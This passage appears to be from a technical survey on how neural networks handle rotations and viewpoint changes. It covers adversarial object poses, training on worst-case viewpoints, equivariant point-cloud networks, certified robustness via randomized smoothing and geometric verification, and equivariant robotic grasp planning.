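To separate the causes, a second test started from 100 poses of each object that the network classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time. A random new angle caused an error in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the axis, and a random sideways shift did so in 42%. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. But the starting poses were also random, and many may have been near the edge of a small range of poses that the network got right. If a bus started upright and seen from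 the front, the network could well tolerate a larger turn.

Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side.

The poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled other networks. AlexNet, an older classifier, got 99.9% of them wrong, but it also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so this is little evidence of a shared weakness. YOLOv3, a program that locates objects in images, provides better evidence. It was trained on different photographs and still got 75.5% wrong.

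Alcorn and colleagues then trained AlexNet on misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise 30 particular models from all sides, which is much easier than recognising any fire truck.

### Viewpoints around real objects

These attacks needed a computer model of each object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a network that learns the color and density at every point in space from photographs of the object. The network can then render the object from new viewpoints.

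A viewpoint *v* consists of three angles and three shifts of the camera. ViewFool looks for a whole distribution *p* of harmful viewpoints, by maximising

average over v from p of L(f(R(v)), y) + λ · H(p),

where R(v) is the rendered image and the entropy *H* is larger when the distribution is more spread out. The entropy term matters because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the chosen point, and because a NeRF reproduces the object imperfectly. A viewpoint in the middle of a wide harmful region is more likely to survive both errors.

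Dong and colleagues tested 100 synthetic objects. They let the camera go all the way round each object but limited its tilt so that people could still recognise the object. The table gives error rates in percent. For comparison, the two classifiers got 19% and 21% wrong on the images used to train the NeRFs.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 54 | 48 |
| Viewpoints from the learned distribution | 89 | 82 |
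| Centre of the distribution, NeRF image | 98 | 92 |
| Centre of the distribution, original object | 91 | 88 |

The harmful regions were wide. Adding the entropy term increased the standard deviation of the horizontal angle from about 5 to 22 degrees, while the share of viewpoints from which ResNet-50 misclassified the object fell only from 92% to 89%. Engstrom and colleagues had found that harmful angles for flat rotations were scattered among harmless ones, but here the classifier could still fail when the camera was only near a bad viewpoint.

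The attack also worked on physical objects. The researchers photographed eight of them with a phone, trained a NeRF on each set of photos, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint that ViewFool selected. For seven objects, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple, ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side.

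Dong and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-V from 10,000 images taken from the viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70% to 80% from ordinary viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Training against pixel attacks or with augmentations designed for noise and blur did not help much. Since the search for viewpoints targeted only ResNet-50, a separate search against each of the other classifiers would probably have found more errors.

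### Training on the worst viewpoints

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle as worst-of-ten training, but uses NeRF images from harmful viewpoints instead of flat rotations.

Ruan and colleagues made this practical with two changes. They fitted a mixture of 15 bell-shaped distributions, because a single one covers only one region of harmful viewpoints, and a network trained on it can learn to resist only that region. They also found that objects of the same class, such as different sofas, have similar harmful viewpoints, so in each round of training the program could update the viewpoints for one object per class and use them for the others.

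They built 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes, trained on nine objects from each class and tested on the tenth. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary photographs and under a new search for harmful viewpoints.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
| Random viewpoints | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
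| Worst viewpoints | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

Accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Unlike the training used by Alcorn and colleagues, this training generalised to objects the network had not seen. A likely reason is that it used nine objects per class instead of one, although the networks and the allowed poses also differed.

The benefit was much smaller on real photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39%. On video frames of real objects, it rose by 5.5 points for cameras but by less than one point for chairs and shoes. Much of what the network learned may therefore apply only to rendered images, or only to the viewpoints that the search selects. A longer version of the work, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues,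 2023), added ViewRS, a method that certifies a radius of viewpoint change within which the answer stays the same.

### People and vision-language models

People easily recognize objects from most of these views if they have time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models 147 drawings of 51 kinds of object. They chose between the right name and a wrong one for each drawing, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

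| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The selection was somewhat unfair to the networks. Another network, EfficientNet, had misidentified nearly half of the turned drawings, and the wrong names came from its guesses. But on the turned drawings that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers averaged only 80%, while people were almost always correct.

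People who saw a drawing for 40 milliseconds scored about as low as the classifiers but made different mistakes. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, whereas people mostly recognised the overall shape. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, because the shapes are similar and the details matter. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that extra viewing time lets the brain process the image repeatedly, which a single-pass network can't do.

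Gemini's score was close to that of people with no time limit, so a model can do well on unusual poses without any mathematical guarantee. It is unclear why Gemini did so much better than the other models, since its training data aren't public. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the drawings were not chosen to fool them in particular.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for changes that cause errors in vision-language models. Their program starts from a single photograph, so it must generate whatever the photograph doesn't show. These images caused errors in a range of models, and the researchers reproduced some of the errors with physical objects.

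When a model is asked how far an object has turned, its answer should change with the size of the turn. The 12 vision-language models in *Rotated, but How Far?* detected a turn in 87.8% of cases on average, but their estimates of its size tended to fall on a few standard angles.

Three-dimensional input alone doesn't make a model reliable under rotation. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026) tested five language models that take whole 3D scenes as input. They scored between 6.6% and 18.2% on a measure that requires answers to stay correct as the viewpoint rotates. Questions about distance and direction were hard for all five.

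### Point clouds

A point cloud describes an object by the coordinates of many points on its surface. A program rotates the cloud by multiplying every point by the same 3 by 3 matrix. The distances between the points stay the same and the reverse rotation restores the original, so the rotation group acts exactly on this kind of data. This holds if the cloud covers the whole object, but a depth camera records only the near side, so turning the object reveals new points.

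Ordinary point-cloud classifiers are easy to fool. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked them with isometries, which are transformations that preserve all distances, such as rotations. Their first attack searched for isometries using Thompson sampling, which tries options more often if they have worked before. On ModelNet40, a set of computer models in 40 classes, it succeeded more than 95% of the time without access to the network's internals. A second attack used the network's internals and allowed slight distortions of distance, and succeeded between 98.88% and 100% of the time.

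Training can remove much of this weakness. *ART-Point* (2022) trains classifiers on rotations that a gradient search selects to cause errors. Under attack, these classifiers were up to 31.2 percentage points more accurate than those trained on random rotations. With this training, a standard network called DGCNN scored between 90.5% and 91.5% in three rotation tests. As with photographs, training on harmful transformations worked better than training on random ones, but a classifier may still fail on a rotation that the search missed.

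An exactly rotation-invariant network gives the same output however an object is rotated, so its worst-case accuracy over rotations equals its ordinary accuracy. Isometries also include mirror reflections, so a network that is invariant only to rotations may still fail on a mirrored object. A network that uses only the distances between points is invariant to both rotations and reflections. Neither network has a guarantee against an attack that also distorts the distances, which needs the kind of proof that the next section describes.

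### Built-in symmetry and larger networks

A common objection to built-in symmetry is that a larger network could learn it from data. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* with Rapidash, a point-cloud network whose symmetry they could switch on and off without changing most of the design.

Three versions labelled the parts of objects in ShapeNet, such as the wings and tail of an aeroplane. The first was equivariant only to shifts. The second was also symmetric under rotations but compared points only by distance. The third kept features for many directions at every point, like a group convolution in three dimensions. The table gives the average overlap between the predicted and true parts, in percent.

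| | Standard orientation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 85.20 | 31.58 |
| Rotations and shifts, distances only | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Rotations and shifts, with directions | 84.27 | 84.17 |

When all the objects were in their standard orientation, the network with the least symmetry did best by a small margin, but it was nearly useless once the objects were rotated. The distance-only network has the same symmetry as the directional one, but it scored low because it discards information that the task needs.

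In a separate set of runs, widening the shifts-only network until training took about ten times as long barely helped. Its score rose from 85.26% to 85.38% in the standard orientation and from 31.41% to 32.78% under rotation. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the training data had no objects rotated like those in the test, and extra capacity can't make up for that. A fairer test would also train the large network on rotated examples.

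Molecules provide better evidence because they have no standard orientation. In predicting the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread, the directional network had an average error of 0.0104 debye. The shifts-only network's average error was 0.0221 debye, and a difference remained after longer training.

The directional network also had a clear advantage when the output had to rotate with the input. After training on 200 examples of human movement, the networks had to predict where the body would move next. The directional network's error was 5.43 in the original orientation and 5.42 after rotation, while the shifts-only network's rose from 5.56 to 52.68. The distance-only network's error was above 100 in both cases. It is invariant, so like the invariant model in the arrowhead example, it can't output a direction.

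These were fairly small experiments with convolutional networks, and each run in the comparison of molecule generators was limited to nine hours of training. Vadgama and colleagues also cite EScAIP, a materials model without strict rotational symmetry, which matched or beat equivariant models after extensive scaling. Built-in symmetry therefore seems to help when data are scarce or when test objects appear in orientations missing from training. It is still unclear whether it helps very large networks trained on abundant rotated data.

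### Telling the network which way is up

A rotation-invariant network can't use an object's orientation even when it would help, for instance to tell the top of a cabinet from its base. Vadgama and colleagues therefore gave Rapidash a reference frame *Z*, a set of axes that records how the object is oriented. The network then satisfies

f(gX, gZ) = f(X, Z),

where *X* is the point cloud. As with the chance of a successful grasp, the answer stays the same if both inputs rotate together but may change if only one does.

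With the frame, the directional network's ShapeNet score rose from 84.27% to 85.44%, and it scored 85.39% on rotated objects. The frame usually helped on the motion task too, but in one version the error rose from 5.43 to 5.73.

How a network represents information matters as much as what the information describes. Surface normals, arrows pointing straight out of the surface, also describe orientation. When the network treated them as arrows that turn with the object, it scored 84.75% in the standard orientation and 84.65% under rotation. When it treated their coordinates as plain numbers, it scored 85.46% in the standard orientation but 42.93% under rotation.

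The frame helps only if it is correct. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, trained Rapidash on ModelNet40 and then rotated the test objects without updating the frame. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 14.8%. The strictly symmetric version scored 83.7% before rotation and 83.6% after it. A designer who can't measure orientation reliably would have to give up about four points of accuracy to avoid that drop.

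Michaeli and colleagues recovered a little of this loss by breaking the symmetry only during training. They add a signal λp₀ that doesn't turn with the object, and reduce λ to zero by the end. Let h(x) = f(x, λp₀), where *f* is equivariant if both of its inputs rotate. Then h(gx) = f(gx, λp₀), while g h(x) = f(gx, λgp₀). The two differ only in the second input, by at most 2λ‖p₀‖. If each of the *L* layers can magnify a difference by at most a factor *M*, then

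‖h(gx) − g h(x)‖ ≤ 2λMᴸ‖p₀‖.

At λ = 0 the network is exactly equivariant again. Trained this way, Rapidash scored 84.6% with or without rotation.

The temporary signal probably helps because strict symmetry can make a network hard to train. With the signal, an equivariant version of PointNet, an early point-cloud network, improved from 67.5% to 79.6% on randomly rotated objects, with almost no extra computation. An equivariant DGCNN, which already scored 88.3%, gained at most 0.3 points.

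## Point clouds and molecular forces: proving robustness when the answer should turn

The atoms in a molecule push and pull on one another, and chemists train networks to predict the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Each force is an arrow, so if the molecule turns by 90 degrees, every arrow should turn by 90 degrees too. The usual definition of robustness doesn't allow for this. It requires that a small change to the input *x* cause only a small change in the output:

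d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d_in measures the distance between two inputs and d_out the distance between two outputs. For a classifier, δ is normally zero, so the label must stay the same. If the allowed changes include rotating the molecule, a perfect force predictor counts as fragile because its predicted forces rotate too, while a predictor that ignored the rotation would count as robust. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, replaced both distances and showed how to prove that a model meets the new definition.

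### Distance after the best alignment

Suppose a molecule has two atoms, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distance between the old and new coordinates is 2 (the square root of the summed squared differences), although the molecule's shape is the same. Pushing one atom outwards by 0.1 changes the shape, but the distance is only 0.1.

Schuchardt and colleagues therefore align the two inputs as closely as the group allows before measuring:

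d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d_in(x, gx′).

The aligned distance is zero for the quarter turn. If one atom is also out of place by 0.1, the distance is at most 0.1.

They derive this formula from three requirements. The distance must be the same for every version of x′ in its orbit. It must never exceed the original distance, so that slight sensor noise still counts as slight. Within those limits, it must be as large as possible, since a distance of zero between all inputs would satisfy the first two requirements. The first two requirements give d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, gx′) ≤ d_in(x, gx′) for every *g*. So d̂(x, x′) can't exceed the smallest value of d_in(x, gx′), and the third requirement makes them equal.

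If the group preserves the original distance, as rotations and shifts do, then the inputs within ε of *x* are exactly those you can get by changing *x* by at most ε and then applying any transformation in the group. For point clouds, the group usually also includes reorderings, because the order in which a file lists the points has no meaning.

### Undoing the turn on the output

Aligning the outputs in the same way would be a mistake, since it would accept a force that had turned in the wrong direction. Instead, the definition undoes the particular transformation that acted on the input, as the tester did with the grasp planner in the first section. A prediction f(x) is robust if

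d_out(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ for every *g* in the group and every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Suppose a drone films a car from above, and a model predicts that the car's heading is 40 degrees. The drone then rotates so that the scene turns by 90 degrees, and the camera adds a little noise. The correct heading is now 130 degrees, and we allow an error of up to 5 degrees. The table compares three models that all predicted 40 degrees before the rotation.

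| Model | New answer | Direct difference from 40° | After undoing the turn | Difference from 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the arrow with the scene | 132° | 92° | 42° | 2° |
| Keeps the arrow fixed | 40° | 0° | −50° | 90° |
| Turns the arrow the wrong way | −50° | 90° | −140° | 180° |

Only the model that kept its arrow fixed passes when we compare the outputs directly, and only the model that turned its arrow with the scene passes when we undo the turn first. If we aligned the outputs instead, all three models would pass, because some rotation takes each answer to 40 degrees. The old definition often misses the problem because a quarter turn changes nearly every pixel, which puts it far outside a small ε. All three models could therefore pass a test that uses only noise.

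If the group contains only the transformation that does nothing, *g* drops out and the definition reduces to the old one. If ε is zero, there is no noise, and δ limits how far the model departs from equivariance at *x*. The task always determines the group, so a model can't pass by having some other symmetry, and the fixed arrow fails even though it is perfectly invariant.

### A two-line proof

Checking every rotation combined with every small change sounds much harder than checking the small changes alone. But suppose that the model has the same equivariance as the task, so that f(gx′) = g f(x′). Then

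g⁻¹f(gx′) = g⁻¹g f(x′) = f(x′),

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) = d_out(f(x), f(x′)).

The rotation cancels out, leaving the ordinary definition. An ordinary certificate for changes of up to ε therefore also covers those changes followed by any transformation in the group. This avoids computing the best alignment, which is infeasible for some groups.

Some older robustness proofs cover more than they seemed to. The program 3DVerifier proves that the point-cloud network PointNet keeps its label under changes with an average size of 0.959. Because PointNet ignores the order of the points, the same proof covers every reordering of the changed cloud.

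The proof needs exact equivariance, and ordinary training may fall far short of it. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) reports that networks with built-in symmetry satisfied every symmetry check to within 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, while trained convolutional networks without it failed the rotation and reflection checks by a wide margin. Augmentation can help. In one *Certified World Models* (2026) experiment, a network predicted how an object moves when pushed. Its error at unfamiliar angles was 1.84 to 2.75 times its error at familiar ones without augmentation, and 0.93 to 1.02 times with rotated training data.

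Such a network still has no certificate, because a uniform average error doesn't limit the error at any particular angle. If somebody could prove that its departure from equivariance near *x* never exceeds η, the triangle inequality would give a bound of δ + η. Measuring η at a sample of angles isn't enough, because the sample can miss a narrow range of bad rotations, just as a grid search can. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certificates for nearly equivariant models to future work.

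### Randomized smoothing

Most ordinary certificates work for only a few kinds of network, and in 2023 there were none for networks equivariant to continuous rotation. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only a model's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each and combines the results. For a classifier, it returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, which is treated as a new model called the smoothed model.

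The noisy copies of *x* form a cloud that mostly overlaps the cloud around a nearby input *x*′. The original model, however erratic, therefore can't give one label to nearly all copies of *x* and another to nearly all copies of *x*′.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the distance within which the label can't change as

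r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.2 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and *r* is 0.26.

The program can only estimate these probabilities from samples, so it uses a cautious lower limit for p_A, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Sampling also limits how large *r* can be. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least about 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. More noise extends the radius but makes the objects harder to recognise.

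### Noise that turns with the object

Smoothing can destroy the equivariance that the two-line proof needs. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the smoothed model keeps the original model's equivariance under two conditions. Turning the input must turn the distribution of noisy copies in the same way, and turning the original model's outputs must likewise turn the answer combined from them.

Isotropic Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, meets the condition on the noise. The probability of getting a particular noisy copy *z* from *x* depends only on the distance ‖z − x‖. A rotation preserves distances, so

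‖gz − gx‖ = ‖z − x‖,

and *gz* is exactly as likely to come from *gx* as *z* is from *x*. Now suppose the noise is three times as strong horizontally as vertically. The noisy positions of an atom form a wide, flat cloud. If the molecule turns by 90 degrees, the cloud should become tall and narrow, but the program would still produce a wide one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise that differs between input dimensions to improve ordinary certificates. If such noise stays fixed to the coordinate axes, it generally breaks rotation equivariance.

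A majority vote can combine outputs that are labels, since rotation doesn't change them. If the outputs are arrows, taking the median of each coordinate gives a result that doesn't turn correctly. For example, the median of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) is (0, 0). After a turn of 45 degrees, the arrows are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), and their median is (0, 0.71) when it should still be (0, 0). An average would turn correctly, but certifying it requires known limits on the outputs.

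For forces, Schuchardt and colleagues use center smoothing, which returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Rotating the outputs rotates the ball without changing its size, so its center rotates with them. The method also gives a bound δ on how far the answer can move when the input changes by ε.

### Tests on objects and molecules

The point-cloud test used ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1. With noise of σ = 0.2, smoothed versions of PointNet and DGCNN were both more than 80% accurate, and DGCNN's labels were provably stable under larger changes than PointNet's. Accuracy fell as the noise increased from σ = 0.05 to σ = 0.25, from 88.0% to 75.5% for PointNet and from 90.4% to 79.9% for DGCNN.

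The certificates covered changes of up to 0.8, the limit of 3.2σ at the highest noise level. If a change of 0.8 moves all 1,024 points the same distance, each moves by 0.8/√1024 = 0.025, about an eightieth of the sphere's diameter.

The group in this test contained only reorderings, because neither network is rotation-invariant. If the points lie half a unit from the axis, turning the object by 3 degrees moves each point 0.026 units, so even this small rotation falls outside the certificate. With an exactly rotation-invariant network, the same certificate would have covered every angle. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) still describes rotation as particularly difficult for point-cloud models. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports stronger ordinary certificates on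 the ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN datasets. Those certificates would also extend to all rotations only if the whole classifier, including the step that samples parts of the cloud, were rotation-invariant.

The molecular test did cover rotations. It used MD17, which contains many arrangements of the atoms in each of eight molecules. The predicted forces should turn when the molecule turns, stay the same when it shifts, and change places when the atoms are relabeled. DimeNet++, a network with these symmetries, was trained on 1,000 arrangements per molecule. Its average error ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å across the molecules. The average certified bound on the change in its predictions was 2 to 13 times smaller than the average error.

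These bounds apply to changes of at most 2 femtometres, or 0.00002 ångström, whereas a chemical bond is one or two ångström long. Schuchardt and colleagues are concerned with errors from measurement and earlier simulation steps, not with an attacker. They also tried noise 10 and 100 times as strong, and both the certified range and the bound on the output grew roughly in proportion. At 100 times the noise, the bound would therefore be well above the network's test error, even though the changes would still be only a few thousandths of an ångström.

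A more accurate network wasn't necessarily more stable. SphereNet had lower test errors than SchNet (0.45 to 1.40 against 0.51 to 1.89), but its average bounds were about ten times larger (0.35 to 1.61 against 0.04 to 0.12). All three networks have the right symmetry, so the difference comes from how sharply their predictions respond to small movements of the atoms. As with pixel attacks on images, symmetry extends a certificate to all symmetry-transformed copies of an input but doesn't make it stronger.

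The method is also slow. Each smoothed prediction took 10,000 runs of the original network, and certifying 1,000 arrangements took about ten and a half hours on a single graphics card. This would hardly be practical for a simulation that needs new forces at every step.

### When the symmetry is wrong or inexact

The definition can't be used to check whether the chosen group is right for the task. If the group includes rotations, a handwritten 6 and the 9 made by turning it upside down have an aligned distance of zero, so a robust classifier would have to give them the same label. Researchers therefore have to know the task's symmetry beforehand. This is easy for molecules, where the symmetry follows from physics, and harder for photographs.

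For photographs, the smoothing conditions hold under quarter turns if every pixel gets independent noise of the same strength. At other angles, interpolation breaks the exact symmetry that the proof needs. Schuchardt and colleagues add that models without the symmetry, such as vision transformers, sometimes perform better. Choosing an equivariant network for the sake of the proof may therefore reduce accuracy.

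### Certificates for a range of rotations

Another kind of certificate accounts for interpolation. It covers a limited range of angles and doesn't need an equivariant network. In the definition above, ε is set to zero, *g* is restricted to that range and the label must stay the same throughout. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a program that produces such certificates. It was developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which want to verify networks that detect runways.

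As an image turns, the brightness at each position follows an irregular curve, because different parts of the picture pass through it. Super-DeepG computes the brightness at a few angles and draws a straight line below those samples. The curve may dip below the line between samples, so the program calculates the steepest slope the curve can have and lowers the line by the largest dip that slope allows. It places a second line above the curve in the same way. Each pixel's brightness then lies between the two lines at every angle in the interval.

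A second program carries these limits through the network's layers. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no angle in the interval can change the label.

| | Range | Correct without rotation | Proven correct over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | not given | 18% |

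Each figure comes from 100 test images. The TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotations. A grid search gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit. On MNIST the two limits are equal, because the certificate proves the classification correct at every angle within 30 degrees for every image that the network classified correctly when upright.

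A network can be correct throughout a range of rotations even when a verifier fails to certify it. Cohen and colleagues certified 98% of MNIST images when they divided the range into 1-degree intervals, but only 86% with the same network and 6-degree intervals. The network was also correct on the 12% they could no longer certify, but straight lines fit the pixel curves badly over wide intervals. Narrow intervals need more computation, so speed matters. DeepG, an earlier program, took 211 seconds per image to reach 98%, and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds.

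### Certificates for camera motion

A road sign or a runway is flat, so a new viewpoint reveals no hidden sides. A formula called a homography can therefore give each visible point's place in the new picture from the camera's movement. The formula also works for scenes that aren't flat if the camera turns without changing its position. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) combined this formula with the same technique of bounding each pixel between lines.

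The tested networks came from an annual competition for verification software. On MNIST, the share of images that could be certified fell quickly as the camera turned further to the side.

| Turn to the side, up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Tilting the camera up or down by as much as 5 degrees left 5% of images certified. Rolling it about its line of sight, which only rotates the picture, left 61%. For networks that read traffic signs, no images were certified under any of the movements, although many of those attempts ran out of time. For a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, and that had not been trained for robustness, 16% of images were certified for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree.

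These percentages may understate how reliable the networks are. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy for large movements is to divide the range into smaller intervals, which made a large difference in the MNIST test of Super-DeepG. The steep fall with angle probably reflects both real errors and loose bounds, but the certificates alone don't show how much each contributes.

Robustness is even harder to prove for scenes with depth. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test in which a network classifies indoor scenes as the camera moves, using images projected from a dense three-dimensional scan. The example ranges of camera movement are a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree, far smaller than a real robot's movements.

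Nearly all these certificates concern labels that should stay the same. A controller that steers by camera has to change its output when the scene changes, and it should be judged by where its actions lead. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses such controllers and allows several transformations to act on different objects in the same image.

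## Grasping from an overhead image

A robot that picks parts out of a tray often has a depth camera above the tray and a two-fingered gripper that comes straight down. Each pixel of a depth image records a distance instead of a colour. The robot must find a position and an angle at which the gripper will lift an object, and this grasp must turn and shift with the scene. Because the camera looks straight down, turning the tray only turns the image, whereas turning a mug to show its far side reveals surfaces that were hidden.

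### From an invariant chance of success to an equivariant grasp

Let *s* be the image, let *a* be a grasp (a position and an angle), and let r(s, a) be the chance that the grasp lifts an object. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*, assume that for every rotation and shift *g*,

r(s, a) = r(gs, ga).

Turning the tray and the gripper together doesn't change how the fingers meet the object, and gravity still points down. The scene being turned has to include anything the fingers might hit, such as the walls of the tray.

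This invariance determines how the best grasp must behave. Suppose *a*\* is the best grasp for *s*, and let *b* be any grasp in the turned scene. Turning the scene and the grasp back gives

r(gs, b) = r(s, g⁻¹b) ≤ r(s, a\*) = r(gs, ga\*).

Because the chance of success is invariant, no grasp in the turned scene can beat ga\*, so the best grasp is equivariant. Papers on grasping sometimes fail to distinguish the two properties. *Real-Time, Highly Accurate Robotic Grasp Detection using Fully Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) calls for grasp detection to be "rotation-invariant", although its network predicts an angle that has to change when the object turns.

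If several grasps are equally good, the argument shows only that the set of best grasps turns with the scene. The network in *A Planar-Symmetric SO(3) Representation for Learning Grasp Detection* (2024) chose a single hand rotation for a long, thin box but allowed nearly any rotation over the middle of an upright cylinder. *The Grasps Under Varied Object Orientation Dataset* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) also uses the cylinder as an example of an object whose planned grasp may not need to change when the object turns. A planner that had to output one equivariant angle for a cylinder would have the same problem as with the plus sign. A planner that scores every angle avoids this problem, because all the angles score equally and any of them will do.

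### A rod at random angles

Suppose a rod lies on a table, and the gripper has to close across its width to within 15 degrees. The two fingers are interchangeable, so a grasp at 10 degrees is the same as one at 190 degrees, and the distinct grasp angles span only 180 degrees.

A rotation-invariant network outputs the same angle for every orientation of the rod, so it succeeds only when the rod lies within 15 degrees of the direction that suits that angle. If the rod's orientation is uniformly random, this happens 30/180 of the time, or about 17%. Training cannot raise this rate.

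An equivariant network's output rotates with the rod, so its error is the same at every orientation, whether that error is zero or 20 degrees.

| Network | Success at random orientations | Success at the worst orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant, one fixed angle | 17% | 0% |
| Picks an angle at random each time | 17% | 17% |
| Equivariant, always 5° off | 100% | 100% |
| Equivariant, always 20° off | 0% | 0% |

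The second row matters in practice because a failed grasp often leaves the scene unchanged. The camera then takes the same picture, and a planner without randomness tries the same bad grasp again. Zhu and colleagues identify repeated failure as a key problem in their tests, and partly for this reason, they keep a little randomness in the choice of grasp.

Many planners choose from a short list of angles instead of a continuous range. With eight angles spaced 22.5 degrees apart, the best grasp angle for the rod is never more than 11.25 degrees from a listed one, which is within the tolerance. If the tolerance were 10 degrees, no listed angle would be close enough for about 11% of the rod's orientations, and the planner would fail in those cases even with perfect scores.

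### One network for the position and one for the angle

Scoring every angle at every pixel with a single network takes a lot of memory, so Zhu and colleagues split the job. The position network takes the whole image and scores each pixel by the best chance of success available there at any angle:

Q₁(s, x) = max over θ of r(s, (x, θ)).

The program picks a pixel, favoring those with the highest scores, and cuts out a small patch around it. The angle network then scores that patch at each of eight angles, and the gripper turns to one of the highest-scoring angles. The program sets the gripper's height from the average depth around the pixel, without any learning. Choosing the pixel first and then the angle from the patch alone assumes that the best angle depends only on what lies near the grasp point, which is usually true.

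The maximum in Q₁ discards the angle, but the angle network can still find it because it receives part of the original image.

The position network is equivariant to D4, the group of quarter turns and reflections, so turning or mirroring the image turns or mirrors the map of scores in the same way. Ordinary convolution already provides equivariance to shifts. Reflections harmed the digit reader, but they are correct here because the mirror image of a good grasp is a good grasp for the mirrored object, provided the gripper is symmetric too. In more complicated robot tasks, the symmetry may hold only roughly. *MirrorDuo* (2026), which trains robots on mirrored pairs of demonstrations, adds techniques for handling mild violations.

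The angle network is equivariant to C16, the sixteen rotations by multiples of 22.5 degrees. It would normally output a list of sixteen scores, but grasps half a turn apart are the same for a two-fingered gripper, so Zhu and colleagues merge each such pair, leaving eight scores. Mathematicians write the result as C16/C2. The table shows how an invented set of scores moves when the patch turns.

| | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | 112.5° | 135° | 157.5° |
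|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.6 |
| Turned by 22.5° | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.9** |
| Turned by 90° | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

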